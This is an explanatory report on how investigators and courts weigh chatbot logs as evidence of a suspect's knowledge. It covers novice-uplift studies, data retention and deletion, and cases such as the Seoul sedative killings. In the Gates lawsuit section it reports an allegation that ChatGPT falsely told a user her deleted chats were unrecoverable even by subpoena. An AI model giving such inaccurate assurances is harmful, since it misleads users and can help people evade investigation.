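Current models still make serious mistakes on larger jobs. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether models can plan complete cloning experiments. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored highest, at 30.6% overall. On tasks requiring a full laboratory protocol, it passed 27% of the time, and even with ten attempts at each, it failed 14 of the 50. The failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment needed could see the errors. These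 results don't contradict those of Rodriguez and colleagues, because a model can choose the right materials and still get another part of the plan wrong.

### Novices answering questions on a computer

Chatbots made a much bigger difference in an experiment without laboratory work. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with chatbots also beat experts without them on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

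The 4.16 ratio can sound more impressive than the scores behind it. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports accuracy of about 5% without chatbots and 17% with them. These rounded figures don't quite produce a ratio of 4.16, but if they are roughly right, people with chatbots still got most of the answers wrong.

This is the best experimental evidence against the public-availability argument, because the people without chatbots could search the same public internet and did far worse. It isn't conclusive, since the chatbots may have worked out some answers that weren't on any web page. For one set of problems, Zhang and colleagues gave the novices the key published paper at the start, so those problems mainly tested whether people could use a source they already had.

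Both experiments used models from about the same period, so newer technology doesn't explain the different results. Manual work explains part of the difference, but the transcripts show that many participants in the laboratory trial went wrong before they started the manual work. Another likely reason is who wrote the questions. Hong and colleagues note that experts write many benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask. An examiner who wants to know what a chatbot could have told Emil should therefore test the model he used with his own clumsy message, since an expert's version may produce a better answer than he saw.

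The contrast also suggests that chatbots help more with facts, such as the use of calcium chloride, than with manual skills, such as recognising a clean break. How much the need for such skills protects against biological attacks is disputed. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio argue that security experts rely too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent attacks. The trial gives this view some support, because more than half of the novices without chatbots completed cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be harder.

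### Checking each reply against what the suspect did

An investigator therefore can't count every relevant reply in Emil's log as help. Experts should first judge whether each reply was correct, without knowing how his cheese turned out, because knowing that it set may make them too generous to the advice. They should judge the whole reply, so one that names the right remedy but gives a dose that would ruin the milk should not be marked correct.

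The investigator then looks for evidence that he followed it.

| Reply | Followed? | What it suggests about Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | The reply may have helped, and the investigator can ask whether he would have managed without it |
| Correct | No | The reply didn't contribute to that batch, though he may have used it later |
| Wrong | Yes | The reply probably cost him time and milk, unless the failure taught him something |
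| Wrong | No | He may have known better, had another source or simply not read it |

The last row can reveal knowledge that Emil never mentioned in the chat. Suppose the chatbot told him to boil the milk, which would soften the curd, but he warmed it gently and bought calcium chloride instead. He must have got the remedy from somewhere else.

The investigator also has to weigh the chatbot's help against its mistakes. Suppose the reply about calcium chloride saved Emil four evenings of searching, but a later reply gave a wrong temperature, which spoiled his cheese and set him back six evenings. He would have learned a key item from the chatbot and still finished two evenings later than he would have alone. But if he would have given up without the first reply, the six lost evenings hardly matter, because he would never have made the cheese alone.

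## What can be concluded when records are deleted or incomplete?

So far we have assumed that Emil's log is complete, so we counted his failure to name calcium chloride as weak evidence that he didn't know about it. Now suppose his browser history lists the addresses of 40 chatbot conversations, but his account holds only 24 of them. Emil may have named calcium chloride in one of the missing 16, or the chatbot may have suggested it there weeks before 14 March. The investigator has to find out why those conversations are missing and whether anyone still has a copy.

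### Why a record may be missing

| Reason for the gap | What the surviving records may look like | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Old entries expired on a schedule | Nothing on any subject before a certain date | Backups, other devices, receipts |
| The user deleted entries | Holes between entries that survive | The provider's copy, other devices |
| The conversation was temporary | A visit to the chatbot's website with no matching conversation | The provider's short-term copy |
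| The user had a second account or device | The project advances while the known account is quiet | Sign-up emails, payments, phone records |
| The user ran a model locally | The same, with a model file on the computer | The program's own files |
| The legal request was too narrow | The record starts and stops on the dates in the request | A further request |
| The learning was never digital | The project advances and no device explains how | People, books, the workplace |

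Expiry is the easiest of these to recognise because it affects every topic equally. Chrome, Google's browser, normally removes local history after about 90 days. If police seize a laptop on 31 March, its Chrome history will contain almost nothing from the previous year, so even the owner's long-standing interests will seem to have begun around New Year.

A second account is harder to spot because the first may look complete. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that is suing OpenAI, alleges that one shooter kept using ChatGPT on a second account. An investigator who saw only the first account's logs could mistake the switch for a loss of interest.

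Sometimes the full record exists, but the people studying it have only part of it. Fortune (2025) reported on a lawsuit over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of the killings, and the lawsuit says OpenAI declined to provide more. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he ever discussed the killings with the chatbot.

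### How long companies keep conversations

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the current retention periods for most of these records. The API row comes from a 2025 company statement.

| Record | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Saved or archived chat | Until the user deletes it or a workspace policy removes it |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days |
| Temporary chat that the user did not save | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
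| File saved to the user's Library or Space | Until the user deletes the file, or a workspace policy removes it |
| File in a project | Until the user deletes the file or project or a workspace policy removes it, then up to 30 days |
| Some unsaved files in Enterprise workspaces | May expire after 48 hours |
| Messages sent through the API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs, or not at all for customers with zero data retention |

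The 30 days for a deleted chat is a maximum, so the chat may be gone sooner. However, OpenAI may keep it longer to meet security or legal obligations. OpenAI may also keep a copy that it had already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, but an investigator could hardly trace that copy back to Emil.

A saved file can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. If Emil uploaded his aunt's recipe, saved it to his Library and later deleted the chat, the file's upload date would still show that he had the recipe by then, even though his question about it was gone.

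Other companies have different periods and change them from time to time, so an examiner needs the version in force when the gap arose. These were the main rules in late 2025:

- Google deleted Gemini conversations after 18 months by default, and users could choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. With the history setting off, it kept conversations for up to 72 hours. Conversations seen by human reviewers could remain for up to three years, separated from the account.
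- Google also used 18 months as the default for search history on new accounts.
- Microsoft kept conversations with the consumer version of Copilot for 18 months by default.
- Anthropic removed deleted Claude conversations from its systems within 30 days. It could keep conversations flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven.

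Anthropic's rule on flagged conversations matters most in a weapons case, because a suspect's questions may well have triggered a safety system. OpenAI's page gives no separate retention period for banned accounts, but its security exception could cover them. An investigator should ask every provider whether it flagged or banned the account, and what it kept as a result.

### Securing the records in time

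A US agency applying for a warrant can ask a provider to preserve a user's records. Under the Stored Communications Act, the provider must then keep its existing records for 90 days, and the agency can renew the request for another 90. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval to make the request, but it doesn't receive the records until it has legal authority to obtain them. The request doesn't oblige the provider to collect the user's future conversations.

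Suppose Emil deletes a conversation on 20 March. Under OpenAI's ordinary rules, the company will have erased it by 19 April. If police arrest him on 12 April and send a preservation request that day, they may still save the conversation. If they wait for a warrant and first contact OpenAI on 25 April, it is probably gone. The request should name every account they know of, and they should send similar requests to the search company and the provider of any rival chatbot he used.

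Regulation 2023/1543 on electronic evidence has applied in every European Union member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026. It lets an authority in one of these states send an order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another, without going through that country's courts first.

Under a European Preservation Order, the provider must keep the data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30. The provider must keep it longer if the authority confirms that it has issued a request for the data. A European Production Order requires the provider to hand data over, normally within ten days and within eight hours in an emergency. A judge or court must issue or approve a production order for the content of conversations, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, though terrorist offences qualify regardless of the sentence.

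The regulation may not cover every chatbot. Besides communication services and a few other categories, it covers services that store or process data for their users, but only if storage is a defining component of the service. A chatbot that keeps years of searchable conversations seems to fit, but a provider could argue that its main function is to generate answers.

### The New York Times order of May 2025

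Some deleted ChatGPT chats survived because of a lawsuit unrelated to the users who wrote them. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge directed OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", the software developer Willison writes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI confirmed that it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, VentureBeat reported.

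According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans.

OpenAI says its obligations under the order ended on 26 September 2025, but Willison writes that the company was released from them, with some exceptions, on 9 October. The dates can both be right if the October decision excused OpenAI from keeping anything new after 26 September. An investigator should use the September date, because the order may not have protected a chat that a user deleted in early October.

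In October 2025, OpenAI said it would continue to store a limited set of user data from April to September of that year because the newspaper was still demanding it. The data probably starts in April, before the May order, because OpenAI usually deletes chats from its servers within 30 days of a user deleting them, so a chat deleted in mid-April could still have been there on 13 May.

If a suspect deleted a ChatGPT conversation in July 2025, a copy may still exist. Only a small legal and security team can open this data, and OpenAI says it can use the data only to meet legal obligations. The company doesn't say whether those include a criminal warrant for one user's chats. Since OpenAI provides only what a legal request specifies, the request should name this retained data. It should also ask for both sides of each conversation, because the phrase "output log data" may not cover the user's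 messages.

Nora's deleted chats are less likely to still exist if she lives in the United Kingdom. OpenAI said it no longer had to keep conversations from the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

The order can also distort a timeline because it preserved more chats from one summer than from the months around it. Suppose an American suspect asked about cheese at a steady rate throughout 2025 but deleted every chat, and OpenAI supplied the copies it still had. The surviving questions would start in the spring and stop in the autumn, which could be mistaken for the suspect taking up the subject and then dropping it.

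A separate order in the same lawsuit covered 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) describes them as de-identified, so they would be of little use for reconstructing one person's history. Gülen's *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (2025) treats the two orders as one and gives the period as December 2022 to November 2024, so an investigator who relied on it would look for deleted chats in the wrong years.

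The provider's copy may also be incomplete. In July 2026, the New York Times and other news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

### What examiners can recover from a device

Software often deletes an entry by marking its space as free, and the text stays there until something else overwrites it. This is how examiners could recover the deleted Firefox history in the Casey Anthony case. However, they may recover only a fragment. If an examiner finds the words "calcium chloride" in free space without a time or a sender, the fragment doesn't establish a first mention, because the chatbot could have written it.

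Published tests provide little evidence of how often an examiner can recover one deleted chatbot conversation. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues state in their summary that chat history is recoverable after deletion, but they mainly tested removing the whole ChatGPT app rather than deleting one conversation, and they didn't test an encrypted drive.

Even when the text is gone, other traces may show that a conversation existed. ChatGPT gives each saved conversation its own web address, so an examiner can compare the addresses in Emil's browser history with the conversations in his account. The investigator learned of the 16 missing conversations this way. The history also shows when he opened each conversation and may include the title the chatbot gave it.

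A title such as "Fixing soft curd with calcium chloride" would be informative, but it isn't Emil's first mention of the ingredient, because the chatbot normally writes the titles, and it doesn't establish who raised the ingredient. The investigator should put the conversation on the timeline at its recorded time, with the title and a note that the content is unknown.

A gap in message numbers can also reveal a deletion. If an app numbers its messages in order and the surviving numbers jump from 211 to 220, eight messages are missing. If the messages on either side date from 12 and 13 March, Emil probably wrote the missing ones between those times. The gap doesn't show when they were deleted, which could have been the same evening or two weeks later.

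Software can skip record numbers or remove entries without the user doing anything, so the examiner should test the same version of the app to see whether it does this. In the Karen Read case, experts disagreed about whether anyone had deleted the disputed search.

Files and saved memories may also survive. If a chatbot has a saved memory that Emil "makes cheese with calcium chloride" and no surviving conversation mentions it, the investigator has reason to suspect that a conversation is missing. The memory may instead have come from a connected email account, so it doesn't prove that he deleted anything.

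### How missing records weaken the evidence

The likelihood ratio was about 3.3 in favour of Emil not having known, given a complete log and the invented 70% chance that someone who knew would name calcium chloride first.

Now suppose coverage is 60% and every relevant entry had the same chance of surviving. If someone knew, the chance that they would name the ingredient first and that the entry would survive is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The chance of finding no surviving first mention therefore rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. For someone who didn't know, it is still 1. The ratio falls to 1 / 0.58, or about 1.7. Starting from even odds, the probability that Emil didn't know is now 63% instead of 77%.

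The ratio is 1 / (1 − *mv*), where *m* is the chance that someone who knew the item would have named it first and *v* is the coverage.

| Coverage | Ratio if 30% of knowers would name it first | Ratio if 70% would | Ratio if 95% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The ratio falls fastest in the last column. With complete records, an item that nearly everyone who knew it would mention gives a ratio of 20, but if a fifth of the entries are missing, the ratio is only about 4. Under this formula, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *v*), which is 2.5 at 60% coverage, however likely the suspect was to mention the item. For Emil, the examiner's earlier range of 1.4 to 3.3 becomes 1.2 to 1.7.

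The formula assumes that a suspect who already knew about the item named it only once. If he named it in three conversations before the chatbot did, and each record independently had a 60% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one would survive is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The ratio would then be about 2.9, close to its value for a complete log. This calculation holds only if the losses are random.

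### When the suspect seems to have named the item first

Missing records weaken the inference more when the log appears to show prior knowledge. Suppose Emil mentions calcium chloride on 12 March and no earlier surviving reply mentions it. In a complete log, that favoured prior knowledge over ignorance by a ratio of 70. In an incomplete log, he might have learned about it from the chatbot in a conversation that is now missing.

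Suppose everyone who learns about the ingredient from a chatbot later mentions it in a separate conversation. With 60% coverage, the chance that the first conversation is missing and the second survives is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For someone who knew beforehand, the chance of a surviving first mention is 0.42, as before. The ratio is then 0.42 / 0.24, or about 1.8, instead of 70.

The examiner may be able to restore most of the evidence's lost strength by dating the gaps. If the browser history is complete and shows that all 16 missing conversations began after 12 March, Emil could not have learned about the ingredient from any of them by that date. The account's records would then be complete for the period that matters, although a second account could still be missing. Examiners should estimate coverage separately for the days before each key item first appears, because an overall figure for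 the year can hide differences between weeks, including weeks with complete records and weeks with none.

### Why selective deletion is worse

The 60% is the share of all Emil's conversations that survive, 24 of 40. But coverage concerns only relevant activity, and people rarely delete at random. Suppose 20 of the 40 conversations were about cheese and the other 20 about work and holidays. If all 16 missing conversations were about cheese, only 4 of the 20 relevant ones survive. Coverage is then 20%, not 60%, and the ratio is 1.2.

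The ratio could fall even lower, to 1, if Emil removed exactly those conversations in which he had named calcium chloride. No first mention would then survive whether or not he already knew about it, so his apparent silence would be worthless as evidence. A suspect who wanted to blame the chatbot would have a motive to do this, because the replies would survive and the signs of earlier knowledge would not. Someone hiding the chatbot's role would remove the replies instead, which might make the knowledge look like his own.

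The titles and times of the missing conversations, and any files left behind in the Library, can help to show whether the deletion was selective. Without such clues, the examiner should calculate the result for several levels of coverage, including very low ones, and report how the conclusion changes. An examiner who reports only the result for 60% coverage assumes that Emil was as likely to delete conversations about his holidays as conversations about cheese.

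### The earliest surviving entry is only a latest date

Emil's first surviving search about rennet is from 10 March. When records are missing, this shows only that he had come across the word by that date, allowing for the margin of error. He could have first seen it in a conversation on 1 March that he later deleted, or heard it years earlier in a kitchen, so the search doesn't set an earliest date for his first contact with rennet.

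An incomplete log also can't establish whether the chatbot or Emil named calcium chloride first. The surviving entries show only that the chatbot had named it by 14 March and Emil by 15 March. Either could have named it earlier in a deleted message. For example, Emil might have named it on 9 March, five days before the chatbot's surviving reply.

An earliest date has to come from some other fact. If the only calcium chloride Emil ever owned came with a leaflet printed in March, he couldn't have read that leaflet in February, but he could have learned the same information earlier from another source. For rennet, a report should therefore use "no later than 10 March" and avoid "first learned on 10 March" or "began researching on 10 March".

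### What a deletion suggests about the suspect

People delete conversations for many reasons, such as sharing a computer or having asked about an embarrassing illness. Torek (2025), in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted*, describes people who ask chatbots about restraining orders or whether an abuser can see their phone records. Keeping those conversations could be dangerous for them.

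Timing may help separate these reasons. If Emil cleared his chats every few weeks for two years, another deletion in March means little. If he had never deleted anything and then removed 16 conversations an hour after hearing that the police were asking about cheese, he probably thought their contents would hurt him. The examiner needs evidence of when the deletion happened and who did it, since either user of a shared account could have deleted the chats.

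Even if a culprit deleted his chats to hide his guilt, the deletion is almost no evidence of where he got his knowledge. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of culprits delete their chats in the week after a crime, compared with a tenth of innocent people. Deletion is then five times as probable for a culprit. But a culprit who learned everything from a relative and told the chatbot what he was planning has as much reason to delete as one who learned everything from the chatbot. Deletion is therefore about equally probable for both, so the ratio for the source of his knowledge is about 1.

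In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in November 2026, James Gates of North Carolina alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to poison him. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* reports that, according to the lawsuit, she asked ChatGPT whether OpenAI or a court order could retrieve her chat history, and it told her they could not. Quinn's *Man Says ChatGPT Helped Wife Hatch Plot to Poison Him* gives a similar account, in which the chatbot claimed that even a subpoena could not recover deleted conversations. The lawsuit calls this "patently false". These allegations are still before the court.

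If the chatbot did say so, it was wrong, at least for some of the period. CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* dates the conversations to the summer and autumn of 2025. Until 26 September, the New York Times order required OpenAI to keep deleted chats from consumer plans. Outside that period, a deleted chat could remain on its servers for up to 30 days. The chatbot may have confused what a user can recover with what police can obtain. A user can't restore a deleted chat, even through OpenAI's support staff, but police with a warrant may be able to obtain one that OpenAI still has.

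Gates says he found a handwritten note from his wife that included the words "Clear all convos", CBS News reports. The note is evidence that someone intended to delete conversations, but the news reports don't show whether anyone did. Police searched her digital records and found evidence that she had used ChatGPT to research lethal drug combinations, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). The lawsuit refers to hundreds of conversations, so a large part of the record evidently survived. It isn't clear whether it was never deleted or was recovered later. OpenAI told CBS News that it had banned the user and given information to the police.

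The wife's intention to delete her conversations also has more than one possible explanation. Quinn reports that she told ChatGPT she was afraid her husband was planning to poison her. Someone who believed that would have a reason to hide the conversations from him, but so would someone planning to poison him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. Twin Cities News Talk adds that investigators cited a lack of preserved physical evidence and medical documentation, and that she faces no pending charges.

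## How have investigators and courts used the order of queries?

Prosecutors dropped the North Carolina poisoning charge, but a court in Seoul convicted a woman of murdering two men with drugged drinks. The court based its decision partly on when she had asked ChatGPT about the danger. A limited search of public sources found no criminal case closer to a chemical attack in which a court has ruled on chatbot logs.

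### The Seoul motel poisonings

Kim So-young put her own prescription sedatives into men's drinks. The dates below come mainly from the indictment, as reported by the Korean daily 경향신문 in *‘모텔 연쇄살인’ 김소영 공소장 보니…“챗GPT에 ‘수면제 많이 먹는다고 죽어?’*. The questions about drug tests and prison sentences come from the judgment, as reported by Financial News in *Can taking too many sleeping pills kill you?* (2026).

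| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2025 | A man loses consciousness after a drugged drink; he wakes two days later |
| Soon after he reaches hospital | Kim asks ChatGPT whether a drug test would detect the drugs |
| Later in December | The man tells her in a message that, according to a doctor, he might never have woken up |
| 25 January 2026 | She asks what happens if someone takes a lot of sleeping pills; the reply warns of death |
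| 28 January | She asks whether this can kill and is told that it can; she also asks about sentences for causing a death by negligence; a second man dies that day |
| 9 February | A third man dies |

The police account in 동아일보's *챗GPT는 범죄 알고있다”…약물살인-기밀누출 검거 ‘스모킹건’으로* (2026) also placed her questions about fatal risk after the first man's recovery. The police believed she was working out how much would kill. According to The Star's *Suspect used ChatGPT in planning drug killings in South Korea* (2026), they concluded from her online history that she had intended to kill and sent the case to prosecutors as murder. The lesser charge, inflicting an injury that results in death, covers people who meant to hurt someone but not to kill.

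That change of charge depended on when Kim asked about the risk. If she had first asked in March, her questions would not have shown what she knew when the men died. For the same reason, her January questions can't show what she knew on 14 December, when she drugged the man who survived.

The court made a similar distinction when it sentenced Kim to life imprisonment on 27 August 2026. It found that she did not appear to have recognised the specific risk of death at first but came to understand it "through ChatGPT and other sources" as she drugged more men (Shin, *Motel killer gets life sentence as court rejects claim of self-defense*). The court convicted her on the basis of conditional intent, meaning that she foresaw that the men might die and went ahead anyway (Financial News, *Kim So-young Sentenced to Life Imprisonment in Drug-Linked Serial Murder Case*, 2026).

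This finding concerns both the source of Kim's knowledge and her state of mind, but it doesn't distinguish what she learned from ChatGPT from what she learned elsewhere. Her earliest known source for the fact that her drinks could kill was the survivor, whose message reached her in December, weeks before ChatGPT's reply of 25 January. ChatGPT may have added detail about when the drugs are fatal. Kim could also have learned from watching the men. Prosecutors accused her of drugging three others between October 2025 and January 2026, and the court convicted her of two of those offences.

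The court did not need to decide how much she had learned from each source, because conditional intent depended on whether she knew of the risk by 28 January. She asked nearly the same question twice in three days, which might mean that she doubted the first answer. That didn't matter much either, because someone who thinks a drink may kill, without being sure, can still have conditional intent.

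According to 정 (2026), in *‘모텔 약물 살인’ 김소영, 1심 무기징역…“납득하기 어려운 변명 일관*, the court also considered that police did not mention the death of the man from January when they first summoned Kim for questioning. The court therefore found that she thought he might have died but might have survived.

Kim said throughout the trial that she had only meant to put the men to sleep and had acted out of fear after a past sexual assault. The court rejected this, citing her messages with the men on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. She also made denials to ChatGPT. In December she told it she was anxious that police might wrongly think she had drugged the first man, a claim that a reader would have to believe if they assumed she was always candid with the chatbot.

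Kim appealed the day after the verdict. The prosecutors, who had sought the death penalty, appealed about a week later. A limited search found no appeal ruling as of early December 2026.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT his last question about three minutes before the attack. It was reportedly about how to operate a gun.

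Ikner didn't need ChatGPT to learn when the campus cafeteria was busy, but it's harder to tell whether he needed its answers about guns. His training at the sheriff's office doesn't show which guns he could already use, and someone who can handle one gun may be unsure about another.

Ikner's last question is the best evidence that ChatGPT taught him something, because he had only about three minutes to learn the answer from anyone else, whereas Emil had a day in which he could have phoned his aunt. If Ikner didn't know the answer, the reply was very probably his source. But he may have known it and wanted to make sure. Even if the reply did teach him, he might otherwise have worked it out by handling the gun.

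The order of his messages has so far mattered most in the legal actions against OpenAI, where the plaintiffs have to connect ChatGPT's answers to the attack. Florida's attorney general sued in June 2026, after opening the criminal investigation. In August, a survivor sued the company and more than a dozen affiliates (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI told Engadget that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool and "is not responsible for this terrible crime" (*Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). In October, the company asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

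These actions could affect the murder trial. WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that Ikner's lawyers asked in October for everything the state gathered in its investigation of ChatGPT, including material that might help him on guilt or penalty. They may want to argue that the chatbot influenced him. The state would then have to explain why advice it calls significant in one court should matter little in another. It could answer that people who act on a chatbot's advice are still responsible for their actions.

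The two sides argued over this evidence on 1 December 2026. Ikner faces two counts of murder and seven of attempted murder, and the state is seeking the death penalty. His trial is due to start on 8 June 2027.

### The University of South Florida killings

Two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, disappeared on 16 April 2026. Prosecutors charged Limon's roommate, Hisham Abugharbieh, with murdering them. According to Tampa Free Press' *Chilling ChatGPT Queries Allegedly Linked To Deaths Of Two USF Doctoral Students*, Abugharbieh asked ChatGPT on 13 April what would happen if someone put a human body in a dumpster. When the chatbot warned that this sounded dangerous, he asked how anyone would find out.

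The question came three days before the students disappeared, which suggests a plan. Had it come on 17 April, it might have been from someone who had killed in a rage and was wondering what to do next. The state attorney, Suzy Lopez, relies on the timing. "Everything that the defendant was thinking is seen in his ChatGPT questions," she told FOX 13 in *USF murders suspect being arraigned*, adding that the questions show premeditation.

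His purchases are harder to date. WUSF's *Roommate accused in killing of two USF doctoral students pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he bought items such as trash bags before anyone reported the students missing. A friend reported them missing on 17 April, the day after they disappeared, so the article doesn't establish whether he bought the bags before or after the killings. A timestamped receipt would show when he bought them.

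The log shows little about where his knowledge came from. The reported answer was a warning, and putting something in a dumpster takes no skill. He had also asked about guns in the days before the disappearance, according to WUSF's *What to know about how the suspect in the killing of 2* (2026), but investigators allege that he stabbed both students. Without evidence that he tried to get a gun and gave up, coders should mark guns as "last seen", not as a dead end.

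Abugharbieh pleaded not guilty in May 2026. His public defender had declined to comment in April, according to WLRN's *Court hearing set for man charged with killing two USF students* (2026), so we don't know how the defence interprets the questions. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. Tampa Bay 28's *Suspect's defense pleads not guilty in double murder of USF students' case* reports that a status hearing is set for 10 December 2026 and the trial for 3 November 2027.

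### The Palisades fire trials

In Los Angeles, the disputed question came after the alleged crime had begun. A fire started on a hillside at 12:12 a.m. on 1 January 2025. Prosecutors said that it smouldered underground until 7 January, when it flared up as the Palisades fire and killed 12 people. They accused Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver whose phone placed him about nine metres from the first flames, of starting the fire.

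While firefighters were at work, a man later tried for arson filmed them and asked ChatGPT whether someone would be responsible for a fire accidentally started by a cigarette. AP's *Mistrial Declared After Jury Deadlocks In Arson Trial* reports that he made a screen recording of the question and of his calls to the emergency services. Prosecutors said he was creating an alibi, but they might have called the same question planning if he had asked it a week earlier.

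An innocent witness could have asked the same question, perhaps because he had seen someone smoking or was worried about his own cigarette. The defence argued that Rinderknecht was only a witness and suggested that fireworks had caused the fire. The recordings make the question more unusual, since few people film themselves consulting a chatbot, but they don't show who lit the fire.

Prosecutors also used his earlier conversations to show his state of mind. He had asked ChatGPT why he was always so angry, and the jury saw what he had typed on Reddit about billionaires. His lawyer, Steve Haney, called his angry texts "evidence of the man, not evidence of the act", according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*.

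The first trial ended in a mistrial in June 2026, with ten jurors for acquittal and two for conviction. A second jury convicted him on 20 November of one count of destroying property by fire and one of arson. The judge will sentence him on 17 March 2027, and he faces between 5 and 40 years in prison.

Prosecutors changed their case for the second trial, so the conviction doesn't necessarily mean that the second jury found the ChatGPT evidence more persuasive. IBTimes UK reports that they dropped a charge and relied more on location data and fire experts than on Rinderknecht's anger at the rich. Jurors cited his testimony as key evidence (Eastman, 2026, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*). One juror, who told CBS News that he had at first thought Rinderknecht not guilty, spent almost two days going back over the evidence (*Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in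 Palisades Fire case*). It isn't clear from the verdict how much the cigarette question contributed.

### Two explosions in 2025

The suspects in two American explosions died in them or just before, so no court has tested what their AI records show.

On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the blast. Prosecutors accused Daniel Park of supplying him with materials. According to the FBI's affidavit against Park, Bartkus used an AI chat program to research explosives three days before Park came to stay with him in January. Bartkus therefore had access to the program nearly four months before the attack and before the two men began working together in person.

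The affidavit describes research on a particular material. If Bartkus typed the material's name, he had come across it before the program replied. But the description is an agent's summary, and the agent may have taken the name from one of the program's replies. Park spent about two weeks at the house and could have taught Bartkus a great deal that no log would record. The agent had no reason to distinguish Park from the program as a source, because the affidavit's purpose was to justify charging Park. Park died in custody in June 2025, before a trial.

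On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before it exploded. Las Vegas police said at a briefing on 7 January that he had used ChatGPT in the preceding days while planning the explosion. His questions included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He probably asked this before buying something, but it concerns the law rather than anything technical. His military career is another obvious possible source of his technical knowledge. Police would need his training records, and the time of each question and receipt, to work out what ChatGPT had added.

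### What the order was used to show

| Case | Intent or planning | Awareness of danger | Source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Yes, for the murder charge | Yes, central to the verdict | In part, without separating ChatGPT from other sources |
| Florida State | Not yet argued at trial | Not yet argued at trial | At issue in the actions against OpenAI |
| South Florida | Yes, for premeditation | No | No |
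| Palisades | Yes, for state of mind and an alleged alibi | No | No |
| Palm Springs | Yes, in the affidavit | No | No |
| Las Vegas | Yes, by police | No | Police said ChatGPT had helped, without tracing each item |

The last column is nearly empty, as we would expect if courts care mainly about intent. No investigator or court in these six cases has publicly listed the key items and worked out where the suspect got each one. The Seoul case comes closest, but its finding concerns only one fact, that the drugs could kill.

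Six cases are too few to show how rare such an analysis is. Even if they were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 39%, since at that rate six cases would include none about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). The sample also isn't random, because these cases became news partly through the alarming things the suspects had typed, which favours cases where the log is good evidence of intent.

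The method of attack also affects whether anyone needs to establish how the suspect learned it. Using a knife or a lighter takes no special knowledge, so nobody had to ask who taught the suspect. After an attack with a toxin, the suspect's lawyer might argue that he could never have made it, and prosecutors would then need to show how he had learned. They might still do this with his notebooks and equipment, without mentioning the chatbot. People suing the chatbot company, as in Florida, have the most reason to trace a piece of information to the chatbot.

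### Proving who typed a question

Anyone who uses a log against a suspect assumes that the record is genuine and that the suspect typed the question, and these two assumptions need different evidence.

In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party presenting a record to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. This standard is easy to meet, and the other side can still dispute the record in front of the jury. Rule 902 lets a company or examiner certify some electronic records in writing instead of testifying about them. For a copied drive, the examiner normally calculates a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the data. A matching hash shows that the copy is the same as the original, but not whether the original was complete or who wrote it.

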